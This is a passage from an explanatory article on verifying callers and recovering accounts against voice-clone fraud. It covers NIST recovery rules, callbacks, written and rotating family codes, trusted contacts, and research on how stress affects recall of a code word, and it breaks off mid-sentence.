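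- **An issued recovery code.** The service sends a code of at least six digits to an address the user has already confirmed. A code sent by text message or phone call expires after ten minutes, one sent by email after 24 hours, and one sent by post within the contiguous United States after 21 days.
- **A recovery contact.** The service sends the code to a trusted person whom the user named earlier, and allows an extra day for that person to pass it on. It should remind users once a year to review their contacts.
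- **Repeated identity proofing.** The user goes through some of the original identity checks again, such as showing documents.

None of the four depends on remembering anything for years, although a user with a saved code must remember where it is. To recover an account protected by two factors, the user must provide codes from two different methods, provide one code plus a factor that still works, or go through identity proofing again. NIST also says that organisations must not let people use one kind of factor to obtain another, since a thief who had stolen the first would then get the second. Clorox's complaint alleges that the caller obtained both factors without having either.

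An organisation may add its own method, such as a conversation with an agent, but NIST requires it to analyse the risks and document them first. This at least means that someone has to consider in advance what an agent should do when a caller has no proof of identity.

NIST's standard says organisations must not prompt people to use security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose passwords. Nor are these questions among the standard's four recovery methods. NIST had already withdrawn them as a form of authentication in the previous revision. Its *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret", and that people give the same ones to many websites, so a leak from one website endangers accounts on the others.

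The third reason is that a website that accepts near misses, such as "Central High" for "Central High School", often has to store the answer in a form that a thief can read. A website can protect a password by storing only a scrambled version, but it can use that version only to check for exact matches.

Two other rules in the standard also apply to families. It forbids routine password changes and requires a change only when there is evidence of a leak. It also forbids hints that anyone can see before proving who they are.

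### The case for leniency

Strict recovery can lock out an account's real owner. In Amft's table, the researchers lost access to 30 of their own 71 accounts. Thirteen websites demanded documents or similar proof, which the researchers chose not to provide. Someone who had really lost both their phone and wallet might have had no identity card to show.

Some services accept these losses openly. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, cites Reddit, where users who lose their password, second factor and backup codes lose the account "without recourse". That may be reasonable for a discussion site, but it would be cruel to cut someone off from a disability pension in the same way.

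In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer prove their identity by telephone for many services. They would have to do it online, often by uploading documents and a photograph of their face, or visit an office, while the agency was closing dozens of offices. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) cites an estimate by critics that more than a tenth of older people in 35 states would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the requirement to appear in person.

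Oommen and Sharma analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind or partially sighted people about such checks. People who can't see the screen may be unable to line up their face or a document for the camera. They then have to ask a relative or a stranger for help, and may reveal private information in the process. Earlier research that Oommen and Sharma review found that some blind people kept their passwords in unprotected text files because their screen readers could read those aloud. A stricter check can therefore make people less secure if they have to share their secrets to pass it.

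But blind people also need protection from impostors. The largest group of posts, 91 of 219, was about impersonation and fraud. The search terms included "fraud", so this doesn't show that fraud is their most common problem, but the people whom strict checks exclude clearly also want their benefits protected from thieves.

M. Anderson, a member of the public, also objected, asking NIST to discourage security questions instead of banning them. Anderson wrote that devices break, and that in an authoritarian country a phone linked to an account with dissident posts could put its owner in danger. A remembered answer has the advantage of leaving nothing for the police to find, but an impostor may still be able to look up an answer such as a pet's name.

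### Delays, notices and second approvers

A fallback can be lenient toward people who have forgotten their secret and still be hard to cheat, if it requires something that is harder for an impostor than for the owner, such as a wait. Signal's seven-day wait is one example. Three of the websites in Amft's study waited 3 to 14 days before turning off the second factor, and meanwhile sent several warnings to the account's email address so that the owner could stop the request.

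If the owner has a 30% chance each day of noticing a warning and stopping the request, a thief's request would get through a three-day wait 34% of the time (0.7³), but a 14-day wait less than 1% of the time (0.7¹⁴). This assumes an independent 30% chance each day, which is wrong if the owner is away for two weeks or the thief is deleting the warnings from the inbox.

NIST's rules on notices address that weakness. A service must support at least two addresses for each user and notify the user of every recovery. The notice must explain what to do if the user didn't request the recovery. If the service sent the recovery code to the only electronic address it has for the user, it must also send a letter, so that a thief who controls the inbox can't hide every notice.

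A notice without a delay is weaker because the thief may already be in the account when the owner reads it, but it can still limit the damage. Clorox's complaint describes several resets in one day, and a quick notice about the first might have prevented the others.

Getting a second person's approval can be faster than imposing a waiting period. Before resetting an employee's password, a help desk could ring the employee's manager on a number it already has. An impostor who knows the employee's details still can't answer the manager's phone. The manager gets few such requests, knows the employee and may sit nearby. But the help desk must make sure that the approver is someone other than the requester. Two of the websites that Amft's team tested asked the account's owner to approve the request, but the researchers were the only users, so they received the message and approved it themselves.

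How strict the check is should also depend on what the caller could do with the restored account. A help desk agent might restore an ordinary email account after one phone call to the caller's manager, but require a caller from the IT security team to appear in person. People who have registered two ways of logging in, as NIST recommends, are less likely to need an exception. For blind users, at least one of the two has to work without a camera.

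Ruth can't make Daniel wait 14 days for money at a hospital, but she can combine a short delay with a second approver. The family could agree that if a caller doesn't know the word, nobody sends money until Daniel's sister has also agreed, however good the caller's reason for forgetting it. She won't have just heard someone crying in her brother's voice, and she can check the story before she answers. Daniel should know the rule too, so that if he forgets the word, he can tell the hospital the money may take an hour or two.

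## Checks that do not depend on memory: callbacks, written words, rotating codes and trusted contacts

Daniel's sister can check the story without a code word by ringing his usual number. If he answers from home, the man who claimed to be him in the hospital is an impostor. Other checks rely on a written note, an app that displays a changing number, or a friend who vouches for the person. None of these checks requires anyone to remember "heron" after three years, but each depends on something else that can go out of date in that time.

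### Callbacks

A criminal with a good voice clone can call Ruth and sound like Daniel. In a callback, Ruth hangs up and dials Daniel's own number, which she doesn't have to remember because it is stored in her phone. The network connects her to Daniel's phone, however good the clone is.

Ruth has to make the second call herself because fraudsters can fake the number an incoming call displays, as *AI scams*, advice from the British older people's charity Age UK, warns. Krebs on Security (2021), a site about computer crime, tells readers to hang up completely rather than just put the caller on hold, since scammers can get around a hold.

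If Daniel answers and knows nothing about an accident, Ruth knows the caller was an impostor. If nobody answers, she learns much less. Suppose Daniel picks up 70% of his mother's calls. Her callback then goes unanswered 30% of the time if the caller is an impostor, and every time if the caller is Daniel on a borrowed phone because he has lost his own. An unanswered callback is therefore about three times as likely if the caller's story is true, which is far too little evidence to justify sending £2,000. An impostor can also improve his odds by calling while Daniel is on a long flight.

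Ruth can then look up the hospital's number and ask for the ward, or ring people who are likely to know where Daniel is. If she has three such people and each has a 60% chance of answering, she has a 94% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.4³). *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), a guide from the news site anoni.net, points out that asking other relatives needs no arrangement in advance.

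The stored number may go out of date over several years. Criminals exploit this by texting "mum", pretending to be her child with a broken phone, and asking her to save a new number. Eden (2026) quotes a typical message in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*. If Ruth saves the number under Daniel's name, all her later callbacks will reach the criminal. She should ring the old number first, as Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau advises.

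Daniel may also change his number and forget to tell her. Phone companies eventually give closed numbers to new customers, as Krebs on Security (2019) explains, so Ruth could reach a stranger. The stranger probably won't play along with a fraud, so Ruth is more likely to turn away her real son than to trust an impostor. But the new holder of a number may also be able to get into accounts still linked to it. For Which?'s *Phone number recycling investigation*, a journalist entered a mobile number to reset a Facebook password and also saw the profile of the woman who previously had the number. Facebook would have sent the reset code for that woman's account to the journalist's phone.

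In other cases the number is right but the wrong person answers. A thief can usually answer a call on a locked phone, and if he can also imitate Daniel live, he will pass the callback. A hijacker can take over a number without touching the phone by getting the phone company to move it to a new SIM card. Eden describes a case from The Guardian in which the British network EE texted a customer about a new SIM they hadn't requested. The customer contacted EE at once, but a day later the phone stopped working and money disappeared. These attacks take much more work than cloning a voice, so a callback should still defeat most impostors.

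There is little evidence on how often it does so. The closest to a measurement is an experiment in which people received an email in a friend's name, from an unfamiliar address, asking for help with a locked account. Of the 89 people whose reactions the researchers could record or ask about, 52 contacted the friend another way, most often by phone, and four sent what the email asked for. More details are below, with the other results on trusted contacts.

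### What a second channel could have caught at Arup

A second channel provides independent evidence only if the person doing the checking chooses it. According to Dezeen, the 2024 video-call fraud against Arup began with a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The criminals also arranged the call that followed, but its familiar faces and voices may have made it seem like a second channel to the employee in Hong Kong who doubted the message.

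The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reports that the fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office, and that the company began its inquiries a week after the first contact. The same check before the first transfer would very probably have prevented the whole loss. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million. If they were similar in size, a call after the first one would still have saved more than 90% of the money.

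Police said the criminals had made the fakes from past video conferences, according to Construction Management, and Dezeen reports that Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. If these accounts are right, the company's own directory probably still listed a reliable number for the real finance chief.

The employee had reason not to use it, because the transaction was supposed to be confidential and the call seemed to have left nothing to check. The South China Morning Post reported that this was the first such scheme in which Hong Kong police had come across a fake video conference, so training based on earlier frauds would not have helped much. If the rule suggested after the Ferrari call had been adapted to require a callback for every unusual payment, the check would not have depended on suspicion or required the employee to accuse a superior of being a fake.

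### Writing the word down

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, suggested in January 2024 that families write their password down in case they forget it, reasoning that a scammer is unlikely to break into a house to find it. Most people who clone voices call strangers from a distance, so they can't get at a sheet of paper in a drawer the way they could a message in a group chat. A family that writes its password down can also pick a random word without worrying whether it is memorable.

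Only people who come into the house could read the note, such as a cleaner, a carer, a lodger or a grandchild's friend. Most of them won't understand a slip of paper that says only "heron", but after three years Ruth may not either. If she labels it "family code word", a visitor will understand it too. She could write the word in her address book beside Daniel's number, where she will see it whenever she looks him up and a visitor might take it for a nickname.

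Ruth's note helps her check the word, but Daniel has to produce it in a hospital corridor, so he needs his own copy in his wallet. A thief who takes the wallet will have the word and Daniel's name, but will still need Ruth's number and a clone of Daniel's voice, so Daniel shouldn't write his mother's number on the same card. Daniel will also notice that the wallet is gone and can tell the family to change the word, whereas nobody notices when a criminal reads an old message that contains it.

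A photograph of the note would always be at hand, but it may end up in an online backup, where anyone who breaks into the account can search for it. For a similar reason, Age UK tells families never to share the phrase by text or online.

Ruth may also be on a bus when the call comes, with her note at home. She can tell the caller that she'll ring back in an hour. A genuine emergency can usually wait that long, because someone at the hospital or police station can confirm the story by phone.

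Ruth and Daniel could each keep the same numbered list of 20 random words on paper. She asks for number seven, he reads it out, and both cross it off so that an eavesdropper can't reuse it. But both need their lists with them, and the lists eventually run out. An authenticator app automatically generates a similar list that doesn't run out.

### How two phones compute the same code

Authenticator apps display six-digit codes that change every 30 seconds. People mostly use them to log in to websites, and the technical name is time-based one-time password, or TOTP. Two phones can show the same code without communicating, because both start from the same secret key and the same time:

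1. A computer generates a long random key and shows it as a QR code, a square pattern that a phone camera can read. Ruth and Daniel both scan it, and each phone stores the key.
2. To produce a code, the phone counts the seconds since the start of 1970, Greenwich time, divides by 30 and drops the remainder. At exactly 8:00 on the morning of 15 January 2027, the result will be 60,000,000. It will go up by one 30 seconds later.
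3. The phone puts the key and this count through a scrambling function called HMAC, which normally produces a string of 160 bits, or 20 bytes. The same key and count always produce the same string. A different key or count produces an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the key.
4. The last four bits of the string form a number from 0 to 15, which determines where in the string the phone starts reading. It takes four bytes from that point and ignores the first bit, leaving a number between 0 and about 2.1 billion.
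5. The phone displays the last six digits of that number. If the number is 1,357,872,921, the code is 872921.

The calculation needs no signal, so it also works abroad without a data connection, but the two clocks must agree. If Daniel's phone is 40 seconds slow, its count will be one or two behind his mother's and the codes won't match.

Schneier on Security's *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (2025) presented a web page that sets up such a code for two people, who sit at the same computer and each scan a QR code. The two QR codes contain the same key and differ only in their labels, so the entry on Alice's phone is labeled "Bob" and the one on Bob's is labeled "Alice".

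### Reading out half a code each

In November 2026 Terence Eden proposed that a family share one key that generates rotating codes. His family had an emergency password when he was a child, and he says he still remembers it decades later, but he worries that people forget passwords, strangers overhear them and friends betray them. Under his proposal, the person who doubts a caller asks for the first three digits of the current code, and the caller then asks for the last three.

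Ruth asks for the first half of the code above, and Daniel answers "872". He then asks for the second half, and she answers "921". Ruth has to answer too because an impostor posing as her could ask Daniel for digits and say "correct" to anything. Splitting the code lets them check each other without waiting for a new code.

Three digits have 1,000 combinations, so an impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the half Ruth asks for. The chance stays the same when Ruth reads out the other half, because the impostor can simply say it is correct. If criminals tried one guess on each of 10,000 families, about ten guesses would succeed, compared with about 15 for a single random word from the list of 676. If Ruth also accepts the codes just before and after the current one, to allow for slow clocks, the chance rises to about 3 in 1,000. Asking for all six digits would reduce it to one in a million,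 but the other person would then have to wait for the next code to check Ruth.

Eden considers 1 in 1,000 acceptable, and it is acceptable against a caller who is only guessing. A more capable attacker could relay the digits, just as he could relay the answer to a personal question. He calls Ruth in Daniel's voice and, on another line, Daniel in Ruth's voice, then passes each person's half of the code to the other, so both believe the check has succeeded. The 30-second limit makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. One reader of Schneier on Security suggested that an AI could run both conversations and separate them at the right moment. A callback is a better defence against relaying, since the attacker would have to intercept a call that Ruth makes.

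Reading codes aloud is a risky habit. *Double Check that Two-Factor Authentication*, from AARP, the American association for older people, describes automated calls that persuade people to give away their login codes. Ruth's family code would sit in the same app as the codes for her email and perhaps her bank, so she would have to learn that the family code is the only one she may read to a caller.

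### Lost phones and lost keys

A matching code shows that the caller has access to a phone with the key, or to a copy of the key. Readers objected to the 2025 version for this reason, and one imagined a man on holiday who needs money because a thief has taken everything, including his phone. Daniel tells the same story from the hospital. If it is true, he can't give the code, but the thief may be able to if the phone was unlocked.

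Sharing one key across the family makes the damage from a theft worse. Suppose each phone has a 2% chance per year of ending up with someone who can open the app. With five phones, there is a 26% chance of this happening at least once in three years (1 − 0.98¹⁵), and each time the whole family must gather to scan a new key. A shared key also lets a brother pose as his sister, as Eden acknowledges.

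A separate key for each pair of relatives avoids both problems. A stolen phone exposes only the pairs that include its owner. But five people make ten pairs, so they need ten keys, with four on each phone. After a theft, someone has to set them all up again.

Most people will change phones at least once before they need the code, and the key doesn't always transfer to the new phone. The University of Glasgow's *Getting a new phone?* reminds staff and students to keep the old phone until they have used it to set up their login codes on the new one. Those who can't must ask the university's help desk to reset their account. Steiner (2026), in *Getting my TOTP data out of Twilio's Authy app*, recalls that early versions of Google Authenticator had no online backup. The app now has one, but he had meanwhile moved to another app, Authy, where he had 33 accounts. Authy backs up its keys and synchronises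 them between devices but offers no way to export them.

A backup solves a lost phone but gives a criminal another place to steal the key. The family could also print the QR code and keep it in a drawer. Anyone who scans it can produce every future code, so the family should guard the printout as carefully as a written code word.

Someone whose bank code is missing finds out at the next login and soon fixes it. A family code is rarely used, so Daniel could lose the key when he replaces his phone in 2027 and not find out until 2029, when his mother asks for three digits.

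He also has to remember that the app contains a code. Ruth's question will remind him, so this is easier than recalling a word, but she has to remember to ask. No experiment seems to have tested whether relatives can still use these codes after a few years. In *Weekend project* (2026), the developer of an identity-check app for families doubted that even a handful of friends and relatives would try it, let alone use it. The anoni.net guide suggests that families with elderly parents start with a fixed word, and repeats Eden's advice to practise the check in ordinary calls.

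### Trusted contacts on Google and Facebook

NIST's standard lets people recover an account through a trusted person they named earlier. Google introduced its version, recovery contacts, on 15 October 2025, according to Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack* (2025). Google's *Recovery Contacts* explains that other methods fail when people have lost their phone or never updated the phone number on their account.

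Google lets a user name up to ten recovery contacts, each of whom has seven days to accept (*Add, manage & use recovery contacts*). A user who is already locked out can't add one. After accepting, a contact must wait another seven days before they can help recover the account, so a thief who gets in can't add an accomplice and use their help the same day.

When a user is locked out, Google shows them a number that expires after 15 minutes. The user gives it to their trusted contact, who picks the matching number from three shown on their own device. A contact who guesses has only a one-in-three chance of being right. But an impostor who starts the recovery sees the correct number, and the contact may believe him if he reads it out in a cloned version of the user's voice. The contact can guard against this by hanging up and calling the user back, but that is difficult within 15 minutes if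 the user has lost their phone. Google may also put the account on hold and notify its owner before letting anyone in.

Facebook tried the idea much earlier. It began testing "Trusted Friends" in October 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *Locked out of Facebook?*, 2011) and launched it as Trusted Contacts in May 2013. Users chose three to five friends who could give them codes. Facebook promoted the feature as a way to avoid remembering the answer to a security question (*Facebook lets friends help unlock accounts*, 2013). It also recommended choosing people the user could reach without Facebook (Identity Theft Resource Center, *Keep Your Enemies Close but Your Social Media Friends Closer…*).

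In 2022 Facebook told users that it was removing the feature but gave no reason, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). Users who had picked their friends carefully in 2013 lost this way to recover their accounts, even if the friendships had lasted. KOB's *Facebook password security* describes someone a friend could once have helped, the reporter's mother, who had changed her phone number and could no longer open the Hotmail account she had signed up with.

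Facebook's owner, Meta, now offers a support hub and an AI assistant instead. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta says its success rate in recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year, but it doesn't give the rate itself.

### How often trustees helped, and whom they helped

The most detailed test predates both systems. *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, 2009) describes a working recovery system the researchers built for Microsoft accounts. Between March and May 2008, Hotmail users named four trustees each. That September, the researchers invited 43 of these users to collect codes from three of their trustees, and offered gift cards to the fastest. The trustees obtained the codes from a website after the users contacted them.

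Seventeen people succeeded. How good that is depends on whom one counts:

| Group | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 43 | 40% |
| Those who opened the instructions | 30 | 57% |
| Those who reached at least one trustee | 19 | 89% |

The 40% figure is too low for people who are really locked out, because many of those invited never saw the instructions or didn't bother to try. The 89% figure leaves out two people who tried but never managed to speak to a trustee, so it is too high. Eight of the 17 finished within 100 minutes, but five took more than a day, which may be too long when a hospital bill is due.

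Memory mattered here too. Of the 18 people who obtained at least two codes, 13 had to look up whom they had named only four to six months earlier, even though looking carried a two-hour penalty in the contest. Ruth won't forget that she has a daughter, so a family does better to rely on its obvious members than on a list of chosen friends.

The researchers then attacked the system in the email experiment mentioned above, in which 15 people wrote to their own potential trustees from newly created accounts and asked for codes. Four trustees complied, but 52 contacted the real person, which matters more because one warning is enough for the owner to stop the recovery. Schechter and colleagues estimated that such an attack would have a less than 0.5% chance of collecting two codes before anyone raised the alarm, and about a 0.02% chance of collecting three.

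Phone calls were far more dangerous. In nine pairs, nearly all spouses or old friends, each person called the other's trustees to try to get a code, and 19 of 42 calls (45%) succeeded. Callers who knew the trustee succeeded more often (56%) than those who didn't (29%), though with so few calls the difference could be due to chance. If each trustee independently gives up a code 45% of the time and nobody warns the owner, an attacker gets at least three of four codes 24% of the time.

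These callers were friends and relatives, so a stranger in 2009 would probably have done worse. But the designers expected trustees to recognise the account's owner by appearance or voice, and a stranger can now imitate the owner with a clone. Nobody had told the trustees about their role, and trustees who know what to expect may be more careful. Daniel's sister should know that she is the second approver, and that a call in Daniel's voice isn't enough reason to approve anything.

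### Keeping the checks in working order

These schemes replace remembering a word with maintaining numbers, devices and relationships. That is often a good exchange, because Ruth can test a phone number in a minute. But somebody has to do it, and the family's twice-yearly rehearsal is a convenient time:

| Check | What has to stay current | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | Numbers for Daniel and for people who would know where he is | Ring each stored number |
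| Written word | Matching notes in both places | Each person finds their own copy |
| Rotating code | The same key on both phones | Open the apps and compare all six digits |
| Trusted contact | A willing person, and the company's support for the scheme | Ask the person, and look at the account settings |

The checks can also fail together. If a thief takes Daniel's bag, he loses the phone that Ruth would call, the app with the rotating code and the note in his wallet all at once. When he calls from the hospital, he may be unable to pass any of the three checks. At least one check should need nothing that Daniel carries, such as a call from Ruth to a sister, or a word he has practised often enough to remember.

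## The family code word: who has one, who remembers it, and what a wrong answer proves

Few families have agreed on a code word, so few have practised one. Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) reports the security company's March 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of these, 81% worried that someone could steal their family's likeness, but only 18% had created a family code word. The share was lower in New Zealand, where the bank BNZ surveyed 1,070 people in September 2025. According to Scoop's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders’ Online Behaviour*, 53% were concerned about voice cloning and 7% had set up safe words with family and friends.

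People who help someone else with digital banking, usually a relative or partner, have more reason than most to think about fraud. ABN AMRO's *‘Coffee with mayo and onions’* reports a Dutch survey of more than 1,000 such helpers, in which one in six had agreed on a family password with the person they help, and half planned to. The three surveys covered different groups, so they can't show whether code words are becoming more common.

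None of the three gives a figure for how many people still know their word, though the Malwarebytes survey might have been able to collect some of this evidence. In that survey, 16% of people said they had received a call in the past year that used a cloned voice of someone they knew. If people with code words got such calls as often as everyone else, about 43 of the 1,500 respondents had both a code word and such a call (1,500 × 0.18 × 0.16). Nobody has published what happened on those calls, and some of the voices may have been real or a human mimic's.

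### How families choose and use their words

People who don't work with technology use code words too. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many of them had already agreed on code words with their families. But people from one facility who volunteer for a discussion of online safety are probably better prepared than most people their age.

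A participant in *Enhancing Personalised Cybersecurity Guidance for Older Adults in Ireland* (2024) used as her family's code word a word from the title of a television programme they had been watching. If a text claiming to be from one of her children in trouble doesn't contain the word, she treats it as fake. She doesn't have to ask for the word, but she has to notice when it is missing, and most of the bank customers didn't notice when their pictures were missing. A genuine emergency text also leaves a written copy of the word on both phones.

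ABN AMRO recommends something odd enough to be unforgettable, such as "coffee with mayo and onions". The bank offers no evidence that people remember such phrases for years, and Zviran and Haga's students forgot most of theirs within three months. Using the bank's own example would be unsafe because an impostor can read it too. The bank's plain-language guide has a space for writing the password down, and it also offers a flyer with the warning signs of a scam to keep beside the telephone. The flyer may be more useful during a call because it can remind a frightened person to check.

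Some families reuse an old code word. Arminda Downey-Mavromatis, a Scientific American editor, and her parents went back to the one they had used when she was in middle and high school. Allison Parshall's family still has the word from her elementary school pick-up line. These examples show that a word can last into adulthood, but not how often, because people who have forgotten their childhood word have no such story to tell.

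Downey-Mavromatis found it harder to agree on a word with her partner, who kept imagining how a hostage-taker might say each suggestion by accident. An ordinary word carries that risk if Ruth only listens for it, but the risk matters much less if she asks for the word.

### How real scam calls ended

In September 2025, Elizabeth Benz, a mother from Buffalo, New York, heard what sounded like her 16-year-old son sobbing that his friend was dead. A man then took the phone and spent 20 minutes threatening to kill her son too unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart parking lot. Germain (2026) reports in *The secret codewords that scammers hate* that the boy's brother reached him just in time, and that he was at a football game.

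Deborah Del Mastro's five-hour ordeal ended in a similar way, but after she had paid. The criminals said they would release her daughter at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter, who had been at work all along, as Arshad reports. Jennifer DeStefano stopped believing her daughter had been kidnapped when she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip. In all three cases, news of the real person exposed the fraud.

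A woman in the focus groups held by LaRubbio and colleagues got a call from a man who claimed to be her grandson and acted hurt when she asked his name. When she replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up. The question worked because the caller was badly prepared, but an impostor who has cloned a particular grandson's voice will know his name.

Detailed accounts of a family code word stopping a fraud are hard to find, and so are accounts of a real relative forgetting the word in an emergency. Both may happen without being reported, since a scam call that fails because the caller doesn't know the word makes a poor news story, and a relative who forgot the word may prefer not to talk about it. Code words are also rare. If 18% of families have one and half of those remember to ask for it, a criminal who picks families at random will be asked for the word on about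 one call in 11.

In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about deepfake scams and found that they had relied on familiar voices and social context instead of verifying who was calling. They believed impostors more quickly, and checked less often, when the impostor posed as someone they knew moderately well. Seven interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest a gap in most family arrangements. Ruth has a code word with Daniel but probably none with her neighbour or her old colleague, so she needs a check that works for them as well.

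### Finding out whether the family still knows the word

No published study seems to have had families agree on code words and then tested, months later and without reminders, whether they remembered them. Such a study would not be difficult. With 400 relatives, researchers could estimate the share who had forgotten to within about five percentage points. A family member would have to ask for the word, because a researcher who phoned people and asked for it would be teaching them to tell strangers.

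Until someone does this, each family has to test itself. Hany Farid advises couples to quiz each other now and then, because people easily forget a word they seldom use. The experiments on passwords, random codes and vocabulary support both his advice and his reason.

Some people already follow similar advice. Dan Woods, a digital security executive and former law enforcement officer, rehearsed a code word with his daughters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* He described himself as "a little over the top" about safety. Clara Moskowitz, another of the Scientific American editors, chose a word from a funny story about her father's childhood and wrote that her family would "hopefully" remember it, which she could check by asking them at the next family dinner.

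Asking can also reveal that the family never shared the knowledge it planned to rely on. When Tanya Lewis's family listed old memories and jokes that might serve as secret questions, some relatives didn't know the answers.

A convenient time to ask for the code word is after a suspicious message. In almost nine out of ten cases in the ABN AMRO survey, the helper and the person being helped had talked about a suspicious situation afterwards. Asking "What's our word?" during that conversation would take a few seconds.

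### Stress and the person who has to answer

A family may rehearse its code word calmly at dinner, but a call from a hospital is much more stressful. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) combined 113 studies with 6,216 participants and found that stress just before or during recall made memory worse. The effect was smaller for neutral material than for emotional material. A neutral word like "heron" may therefore be a better choice than one that reminds Daniel of his late grandmother, although the studies didn't test code words.

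The body reacts to stress in two stages. Within seconds, the brain releases more noradrenaline, a chemical that prepares a person for action. The hormone cortisol then rises over about 15 to 60 minutes. Cortisol reaches the brain through the blood and acts on several areas, including the hippocampus, which helps people store and retrieve memories of events.

The impairment begins about 20 to 30 minutes after the stress starts and lasts two to three hours, according to *Retrieval practice protects memory against acute stress* (Wolf and Kluge, 2017), a commentary on an experiment described below. Drugs that block either noradrenaline's effects or the release of cortisol can prevent the impairment, which suggests that it depends on both chemicals. However, Shields and colleagues found that a larger rise in cortisol was not associated with a larger effect on memory.

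If Daniel crashes his car at ten o'clock and reaches a telephone at eleven, stress should already be impairing his recall when he tries to remember the word. Stress therefore makes real relatives fail the check more often, but it doesn't make impostors fail more often, because they never knew the word.

Researchers disagree about how much stress impairs recall. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, a systematic review, covers 25 experiments, of which 16 found that stress impaired recall, two found that it helped and seven found no effect. *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory* (McManus, Talmi and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of social stress and found no significant effect on recall. The kind of stress may explain part of the disagreement, because Shields's team also discussed physical stress, such as pain. Someone who has been in an accident has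 probably experienced both kinds.

The experiments also can't show the effects of real terror, since no ethics committee would let researchers convince people that their children were about to die. Participants instead typically give speeches to unfriendly audiences or hold a hand in ice water.

### Whether rehearsal protects a memory from stress

If stress can make the code word harder to recall, Ruth would like to know whether quizzing Daniel helps. Smith, Floerke and Thomas (2016) studied this with 120 students in *Retrieval practice protects memory against acute stress*. Half learned a set of words and pictures by studying them repeatedly, and the other half by trying to recall them. Twenty-four hours later, the researchers stressed half of each group by having them give impromptu speeches and solve maths problems in front of an audience.

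Stress impaired recall among the students who had only restudied the material, but not among those who had practised recalling it. According to *Music performance anxiety*, a review of psychological research on stage fright, the stressed students who had practised recall did better than the unstressed students who had restudied.

Wolf and Kluge pointed out that the students who practised recall had learned the material better overall. Any strong memory might resist stress, however a person acquired it, and the experiment had no group that restudied for long enough to reach the same level. Smith's team also didn't measure cortisol, so it couldn't confirm that both groups responded equally to the stress. The first objection matters less to Ruth than to psychologists, because she wants Daniel's memory to be strong regardless of why that helps.

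The length of the delay is a bigger problem for her. Klier and Buratto (2026), in *Does retrieval practice protect memories against the amnesic effects of stress?*, review two attempts, one by Smith's own group, to repeat the result with foreign vocabulary and a delay of seven days instead of one. In both, stress impaired recall even after retrieval practice. However, *Examining the Role of Retrieval Practice in Improving Memory Accessibility Under Stress* (2018), a doctoral thesis that Thomas supervised, reports that learning the material to a set standard was enough to protect it for 24 hours, and that additional retrieval practice was needed to protect it after a week.

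Klier and Buratto then ran their own experiment, in which 56 men practised recalling the Portuguese meanings of 48 Swahili words. Two days later, 30 of them held a hand in ice water for up to two minutes while facing a camera, then did subtraction aloud in front of the experimenter. The others used warm water and faced no evaluation. The memory test began 25 minutes after the start of the procedure, when cortisol should have been near its peak. Cortisol rose in the stressed group, but those men recalled as many words as the others.

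This is consistent with protection but doesn't prove it, because every participant had practised recall and none had only restudied. Klier and Buratto suggest that the short delay may have helped, since stress is more likely to disrupt a memory that has already become hard to recall. If they are right, a word that Daniel last said three years ago is more vulnerable to stress than one he said last summer. That is a reason to keep rehearsing after the first year, but nobody has tested stressed people on anything they learned years earlier and then rehearsed twice a year.

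### Stress and the person who has to ask

Unlike her son, Ruth doesn't have to recall the word under stress, and she can keep a written copy to check his answer. But she has to remember to ask him for the word, and Farid endorsed code words on the condition that people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask".

Her stress also starts later than his. If she picks up the phone at eleven, the impairment that Wolf and Kluge describe shouldn't begin until about twenty past. Her recall may suffer even in the first minutes, because one theory that Shields and colleagues discuss holds that the earliest stress response already suppresses memories unrelated to the threat. Still, she has good reason to ask early. Del Mastro's caller kept her occupied for five hours, long enough for every stage of the stress response.

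In *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025) tested whether stressed people remember to act when a cue appears. They analyzed data from 101 people at the Naval Postgraduate School, mostly active-duty officers, who steered a robot through a series of rooms. In each room, the participants sorted identification badges into military and civilian, but had to press a different key if a badge belonged to a medical doctor.

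The researchers gave the high-stress group timed problems that were difficult and sometimes impossible, told them their scores would be compared with their peers', and played continuous white noise. This group responded to the doctors' badges as accurately as the low-stress group. Several earlier experiments had also found no effect of stress on accuracy, although in one of them stressed people took longer to respond.

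That is mildly good news for Ruth, but the officers had received their instructions shortly before and knew such badges would appear, while she may have made her plan two years ago. A criminal who shouts orders also leaves her little attention to spare. McGuire and Gutzwiller describe an earlier study in which a very demanding second task made people miss their cues, but a moderately demanding one didn't.

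The cue was obvious in all these experiments, which supports the earlier suggestion that Ruth ask for the code word whenever a caller wants money. An expert Germain quotes follows a similar rule. He doesn't ask his wife for their password when she wants him to pick up milk, but he would if she said she had been in an accident and needed him to transfer money.

### What a wrong answer proves

Suppose Ruth asks, and the caller gets the word wrong or says he can't remember it. ABN AMRO tells customers they will then know right away that the caller is a scammer. Whether that is true depends on how often real relatives forget the word.

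Let p be the share of urgent calls that are fake, and f the share of real relatives who fail to give the word. If impostors always fail, the chance that a caller who has failed is an impostor is

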